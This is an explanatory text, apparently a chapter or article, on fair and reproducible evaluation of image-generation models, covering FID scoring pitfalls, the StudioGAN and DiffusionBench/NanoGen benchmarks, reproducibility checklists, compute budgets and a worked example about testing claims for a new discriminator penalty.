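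Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs*, recommend using several feature networks together. They repeated Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' test, which selects generated faces by their Inception classes. This selection lowered the FID from 2.81 to 2.65, but the same distance computed with features from another network, ConvNeXt, barely changed, from 78.03 to 78.19. They dropped the networks whose scores this selection could artificially improve, along with those that largely duplicated others, and kept six. On ImageNet, these six ranked StyleGAN-XL above BigGAN and BigGAN-deep, as human raters did. All three models are GANs, so this result doesn't test whether the six networks give a fair comparison with diffusion models.

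## Which practices make a comparison trustworthy, and what do they cost?

The most useful practice is to retrain the older methods in the same code and on the same images as the new one, and to score all of them with the same program. This takes a lot of computing and still doesn't settle how much tuning each method should get. Publishing settings or filling in a conference checklist takes much less work and helps readers see where a comparison is unfair, though it doesn't make the comparison fair.

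### What each remedy prevents

| Practice | Problem it prevents | Problem that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining baselines in one codebase | differences in data preparation, network details and software | a baseline with poor settings |
| Publishing the full configuration | settings that nobody else can check or copy | settings that favour one method |
| Standard scoring code | different scores for the same images | a metric that prefers the worse images |
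| Reporting scores by tuning budget | a win that comes only from extra trials | search ranges that favour one method |
| Conference checklist | silence about code, settings and error bars | any mismatch that the authors admit to |

One programming mistake in a shared codebase can affect every method in it. Lee and Town guarded against this in their library, Mimicry, by reproducing published scores before producing new ones and by writing more than 100 automated tests. Mimicry also saves the main hyperparameters of each experiment in a file and stops with an error if somebody resumes the experiment with different values.

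Full configurations matter because a paper alone is often not enough to reproduce its results. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites an attempt to replicate 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5%. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they didn't reply. Missing information could explain this gap, but authors who trusted their results may also have been more willing to help.

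Standard scoring code is as necessary for newer metrics as for FID. Kang and colleagues scored two versions of BigGAN with features from Swin-T, a more recent image classifier than Inception. With bilinear resizing, BigGAN-deep scored 13.93 and BigGAN 19.15 (lower is better). With Lanczos resizing, they scored 22.5 and 30.36. BigGAN-deep scored better with both methods, but comparing its Lanczos score with BigGAN's bilinear score would make BigGAN look better.

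Reporting by tuning budget needs no extra training after a random search, as long as the authors have saved the score of every trial.

### What a checklist achieves

In 2019, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist and asked, but did not require, them to publish their code. At submission, 40% of papers had code. Among the final versions of accepted papers, 74.4% did, compared with less than 50% the year before. Pineau and colleagues, who helped run the programme, say they have no conclusive evidence that it improved the quality of the papers.

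The answers show that a checklist can enforce little. For 36% of submissions, authors said that error bars were not applicable to their results, while for 89% they said they had described how they ran their experiments. At least 25% of submissions must therefore have included both answers. Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist useful for judging a paper. Reviewers said in 5,298 reports that code was available, and in 2,255 of those they said they had looked at it.

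R3GAN's paper includes a later version of the NeurIPS checklist, in which Huang and colleagues answered "No" on error bars because each experiment takes days or weeks. The answer is honest, but small differences remain uncertain without error bars. The checklist's questions about experiments cover settings, code, error bars and computing resources, but not whether authors tuned the baselines as carefully as their own method. Authors can therefore answer "Yes" to all of them and still compare a tuned method with an untuned one.

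Some authors can't share everything. Pineau and colleagues list confidential data, proprietary software and experiments too expensive for others to repeat. They also report the objection that rerunning the original code repeats its mistakes, whereas reimplementing the method from its description may reveal them. Rerunning and reimplementing are both worth doing, since the original code makes it easier to find out why a new version behaves differently.

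### StudioGAN's protocol, step by step

Kang and colleagues proposed a protocol for GANs and used it for the StudioGAN benchmark. It has four rules for training:

1. If the training images need resizing, use a high-quality function such as PIL's bicubic or Lanczos.
2. Save the prepared images without loss, for example as PNG files, or as high-quality JPEGs.
3. Do not round the pixel values unnecessarily.
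4. When scoring a generator during training, freeze its batch-normalisation layers.

Six more rules cover evaluation:

1. Save the generated images as PNG files, with correct rounding.
2. Resize real and generated images with the function that suits the feature network, which is PIL bilinear for Inception and PIL bicubic for Swin-T.
3. Report FID or a similar distance, together with separate measures of quality and variety, such as precision and recall.
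4. If the generator has batch normalisation, use standing statistics.
5. Name the data set, the part of it that serves as the reference set, and the number of reference images.
6. Give the versions of the deep-learning framework and the other libraries.

These rules handle image preparation and scoring well, but they don't cover architecture, tuning or training seeds. In the benchmark, each method keeps the generator and discriminator from its original paper, so a gap between two methods may come from their networks. Kang and colleagues don't say how many hyperparameter settings they tried for each method. They averaged three training runs on CIFAR-10 and two on their smaller versions of ImageNet, and trained only once on the other data sets. They also restarted experiments that collapsed early, so the scores don't show how often each method fails.

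The benchmark also includes models that other groups had trained. For each one, Kang and colleagues used the resizing function that gave the lowest FID. StyleGAN-XL therefore has an FID of 2.32 on ImageNet, compared with 2.51 using the bilinear function. Choosing the function this way is a reasonable way to guess how the original group prepared its images, but it can only improve a model's score.

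Following all ten rules would not reveal whether a GAN generates images of the requested class. On 100 ImageNet classes that are hard to classify, ContraGAN had a better FID than BigGAN (21.14 against 24.40), but Inception recognised the requested class in only 2.63% of ContraGAN's images, compared with 23.68% of BigGAN's. Kang and colleagues found this with an extra test, and a benchmark of class-conditional GANs should include a similar one.

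### DiffusionBench and NanoGen

A recent shared codebase controls much more of the training. *DiffusionBench* (Leng, Singh and colleagues, June 2026) released a benchmark along with a training framework called NanoGen. It covers diffusion and flow models but not GANs, though a GAN version could follow the same design.

NanoGen uses the same transformer network, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and scoring program to generate ImageNet pictures of a requested class and to generate pictures from a written description. Switching between these tasks requires changing about 12 lines in a configuration file, to replace the data set and the part that processes the class or text. The recipe allows some exceptions. Most models learn to predict the velocity, a mixture of image and noise, but methods designed to predict the clean image still do so.

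Leng and colleagues first trained six published methods again, keeping each method's architecture, training length and approximate size. These are the FIDs on ImageNet:

| Method | Published FID | NanoGen FID | Parameters, published and NanoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAE | 2.16 | 2.07 | 839 and 847 million |
| E2E-VAVAE | 5.26 | 3.64 | 675 and 680 million |
| E2E-VAVAE with REPA | 3.46 | 2.88 | 675 and 681 million |
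| PixNerd | 2.64 | 2.58 | 458 and 446 million |
| JiT | 8.62 | 5.49 | 131 and 88 million |
| PixelGen | 7.53 | 7.52 | 459 and 458 million |

All six scores are at least slightly better than the published ones. JiT's FID fell by 36% even though its new network is a third smaller, so size can't explain the improvement. Leng and colleagues treat the table as a check that NanoGen works. It shows that their baselines aren't weak, but a faithful copy of JiT shouldn't be 3.13 points better, and the cause is unclear. A fair comparison between JiT and a new method developed in NanoGen would use JiT's NanoGen score of 5.49, not the published 8.62.

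### Do the rankings on the two tasks disagree?

For the main comparison, Leng and colleagues trained 21 latent diffusion models on both tasks. The models are nearly the same size and differ mainly in the encoder that compresses the images. Leng and colleagues then correlated ImageNet FID with three scores for how well pictures match their descriptions. The correlations range from -0.377 to -0.580, and the paper concludes that the tasks are not strongly correlated.

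The correlations are negative because a lower FID is better, while the other three scores are better when higher. Models good at one task therefore tend to be good at the other. Perfect agreement would give a correlation of -1. FID accounts for between 14% and 34% of the variance in the other scores, so the two rankings partly agree.

The agreement is clearest among the top models, where the three with the lowest FIDs also have the three highest scores on GenEval, one of the text-to-image tests. It is much weaker in the middle. For example, a model that uses the SpatialPE-L encoder ranks tenth on FID, at 1.86, but last on GenEval, at 0.535. Leaving out this model would strengthen the correlation between FID and GenEval from -0.56 to -0.71. There is no good reason to leave it out, but the size of the change shows how imprecise a correlation over 21 models is. A rough 95% interval runs from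 -0.81 to -0.20 for the strongest of the three correlations and from -0.70 to 0.07 for the weakest.

Noise in the text-to-image scores may also hide some agreement. When Leng and colleagues trained one of the best models for twice as long, its GenEval score fell from 0.675 to 0.625, although they thought the longer training gave better pictures. That drop is about a third of the range across the 21 models.

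The correlations also depend on which models are included. Leng and colleagues left out MeanFlow, which generates an image in one or two steps, and models that generate pixels directly. Both kinds do much worse on both tasks, so including them would have made the correlation stronger. Leaving them out was sensible because Leng and colleagues wanted to know whether FID can separate the best current models. FID is a better guide for choosing between broad families, since these rank in the same order on both tasks.

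The advice to report results on both ImageNet and text-to-image generation is sound. If two latent models have ImageNet FIDs of 1.6 and 1.9, those scores are little help in predicting which one will follow a written description better.

### When a shared recipe is unfair

A shared training recipe can still suit some methods better than others. NanoGen trains each model for 80 passes through ImageNet, which favours methods that learn quickly. Leng and colleagues expect models with ordinary encoders to catch up somewhat with longer training. NanoGen also uses the same learning rate for every model, which can suit some better than others.

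Guidance strength, the one setting that they tuned separately for each method on ImageNet, changes which models rank first. Eight of the 21 models use a pretrained vision network as the encoder, and 13 use a variational autoencoder. Without guidance, all eight have better FIDs (2.08 to 3.61) than any of the 13 (4.19 to 15.75). With tuned guidance, six of the 13 score between 1.37 and 1.67, better than the best of the eight (1.74). If guidance had been fixed at zero to treat every method equally, the models with pretrained vision encoders would have ranked first.

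Benchmark designers can make a comparison fairer by fixing only what the methods have in common, such as the data, the scoring and the total compute limit, and tuning everything else separately for each method within that limit. They can also report scores at two training lengths. If the methods rank differently at the two lengths, anyone claiming that one method is better has to state the training length.

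A standard benchmark also gives a whole field the same target, and after enough papers have tried to lower FID on one data set, some of the improvements will work only there. Lee and Town, for example, compared SNGAN with SSGAN, which builds on it, in a shared codebase. SSGAN beat SNGAN on CIFAR-10 but had a worse FID on celebrity faces at 128 pixels (15.18 against SNGAN's 12.93), so testing only on CIFAR-10 would have made it look like a plain improvement.

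Adding a second task helps, but researchers can learn to exploit that one too. Leng and colleagues raised a model's GenEval score to 0.90 by training it further on a small set of selected images. They warn that such high scores may not come from a generally better model. They therefore ban this extra training from their benchmark, and they say the benchmark will need new tests as methods begin to do well on the current ones.

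### What small groups can afford

One text-to-image run in NanoGen takes about ten hours on 32 H200 graphics processors, or 320 processor-hours. Latent models need about as many for an ImageNet run, so training 21 models once on both tasks takes roughly 13,000 processor-hours. Few university groups can pay for the roughly 134,000 processor-hours needed to try ten settings for each model, even without repeating runs with other seeds.

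One way to reduce compute is to start from a public baseline and change one component at a time in short training runs. R3GAN's developers followed this approach less strictly, removing ten features of StyleGAN2 together in their first step. Their eight configurations used 40 million images in total, a fifth of the 200 million used to train the final model on faces. However, the results apply to an early stage of training, and a component that helps then might not help later.

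Another option is to use a small model. In *Speedrunning ImageNet Diffusion*, Bhanded (2025) argues that new techniques for diffusion models are mostly tested against outdated baselines and that the usual large models exclude academic researchers. The paper starts from a recent public baseline with 132 million parameters and adds eight changes, one after another. The final model has 140 million parameters and trains in 80 processor-hours, a quarter of the time needed for a NanoGen run.

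| Change | FID afterwards | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.56 | |
| SPRINT, which skips most of the image in the middle layers | 4.58 | 5.98 |
| Different normalisation layers | 4.56 | 0.02 |
| Rotary position encoding | 4.09 | 0.47 |
| Normalised attention inputs | 4.02 | 0.07 |
| Value residual connections | 3.64 | 0.38 |
| Contrastive loss | 3.61 | 0.03 |
| Shifted noise levels | 3.56 | 0.05 |
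| Equal numbers of samples per class | 3.49 | 0.07 |

Given the 1.3% spread that The FID Lottery measured for similar models, a gap between single runs near an FID of 4 has to be at least about 0.14 to be convincing. Only SPRINT, the position encoding and the value residuals made a difference that large. The experiment's last change only affects which images go into the score, so it doesn't improve training. Bhanded calls the smaller changes "individually modest but consistently beneficial", but single runs can't support this for most of them. The experiment is still a good way to find the few changes that matter.

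Small experiments can also give a misleading ranking. Kang and colleagues made three small versions of ImageNet, each with 100 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, so that groups could test GANs with less computation. StyleGAN2 had a better FID than BigGAN on two of the three. On the full data set, with 1,000 classes and larger images, BigGAN did much better, with an FID of 20.57 against StyleGAN2's 33.40. Groups that use small experiments to choose their settings should therefore compare the new method with its strongest rival at full size at least once before making claims about full-size performance.

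If the group lacks the resources even for that, it can download rival models' weights and score them with its own program. This only requires generating some images and removes differences in scoring, but differences in training and tuning remain.

### Matching the controls to the claim

| Claim | What to fix | What to tune | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method causes a gain | networks, training images, training length and scoring | both methods, with equal trials and ranges wide enough for each | mean and spread over training seeds, failed runs, number of trials, gain on each network |
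| This is the best system | the task, the permitted training data and the scoring | anything, with each rival in its best available version | full configuration, model size, training and sampling compute, scores from more than one feature network |
| This is the best choice on a budget | total computing allowance, including failed runs | each method within that allowance | expected best score at several budgets, time per trial, failure rate, sampling cost |

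A hypothetical paper proposes a new discriminator penalty. The authors train a new network with it, try 60 settings and report the best of five final runs, an FID of 6.0. They compare this with an FID of 9.0 for the old penalty, copied from an older paper. They write in the abstract that the penalty improves image quality, that the system is the best on this data set, and that small groups should use it.

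To check the first claim, the authors train both penalties on both networks in their own code. They try 20 settings for each of the four combinations and then train the best setting five times. This takes 100 runs, compared with the 65 they have already done. The mean FIDs are:

| | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Old penalty | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| New penalty | 8.3 | 6.2 |

Of the original 3.0-point gap, retraining the old system accounts for 0.7 points, the new network for 1.8, the penalty for 0.3, and picking the best of five runs for the remaining 0.2. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.19, a gap between two averages of five runs has to be about 0.28 to be convincing, so the penalty's 0.3 is just large enough. This supports the claim that the penalty lowers FID slightly on the new network, but not that it improves GANs in general, because it had no effect on the old network.

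Testing the second claim doesn't require a shared network. The researchers download the strongest rival's generator and score it with their own program and reference images. If its FID is 5.8, their system isn't the best by this measure, though the penalty still gives a small gain on the new network.

For the third claim, they reuse the saved trials for the new network. Suppose the expected best FID after five trials is 7.1 with the old penalty and 8.0 with the new one, and that the new penalty gives a lower expected best FID only after about 15 trials. A group that can run only five trials should use the new network with the old penalty.
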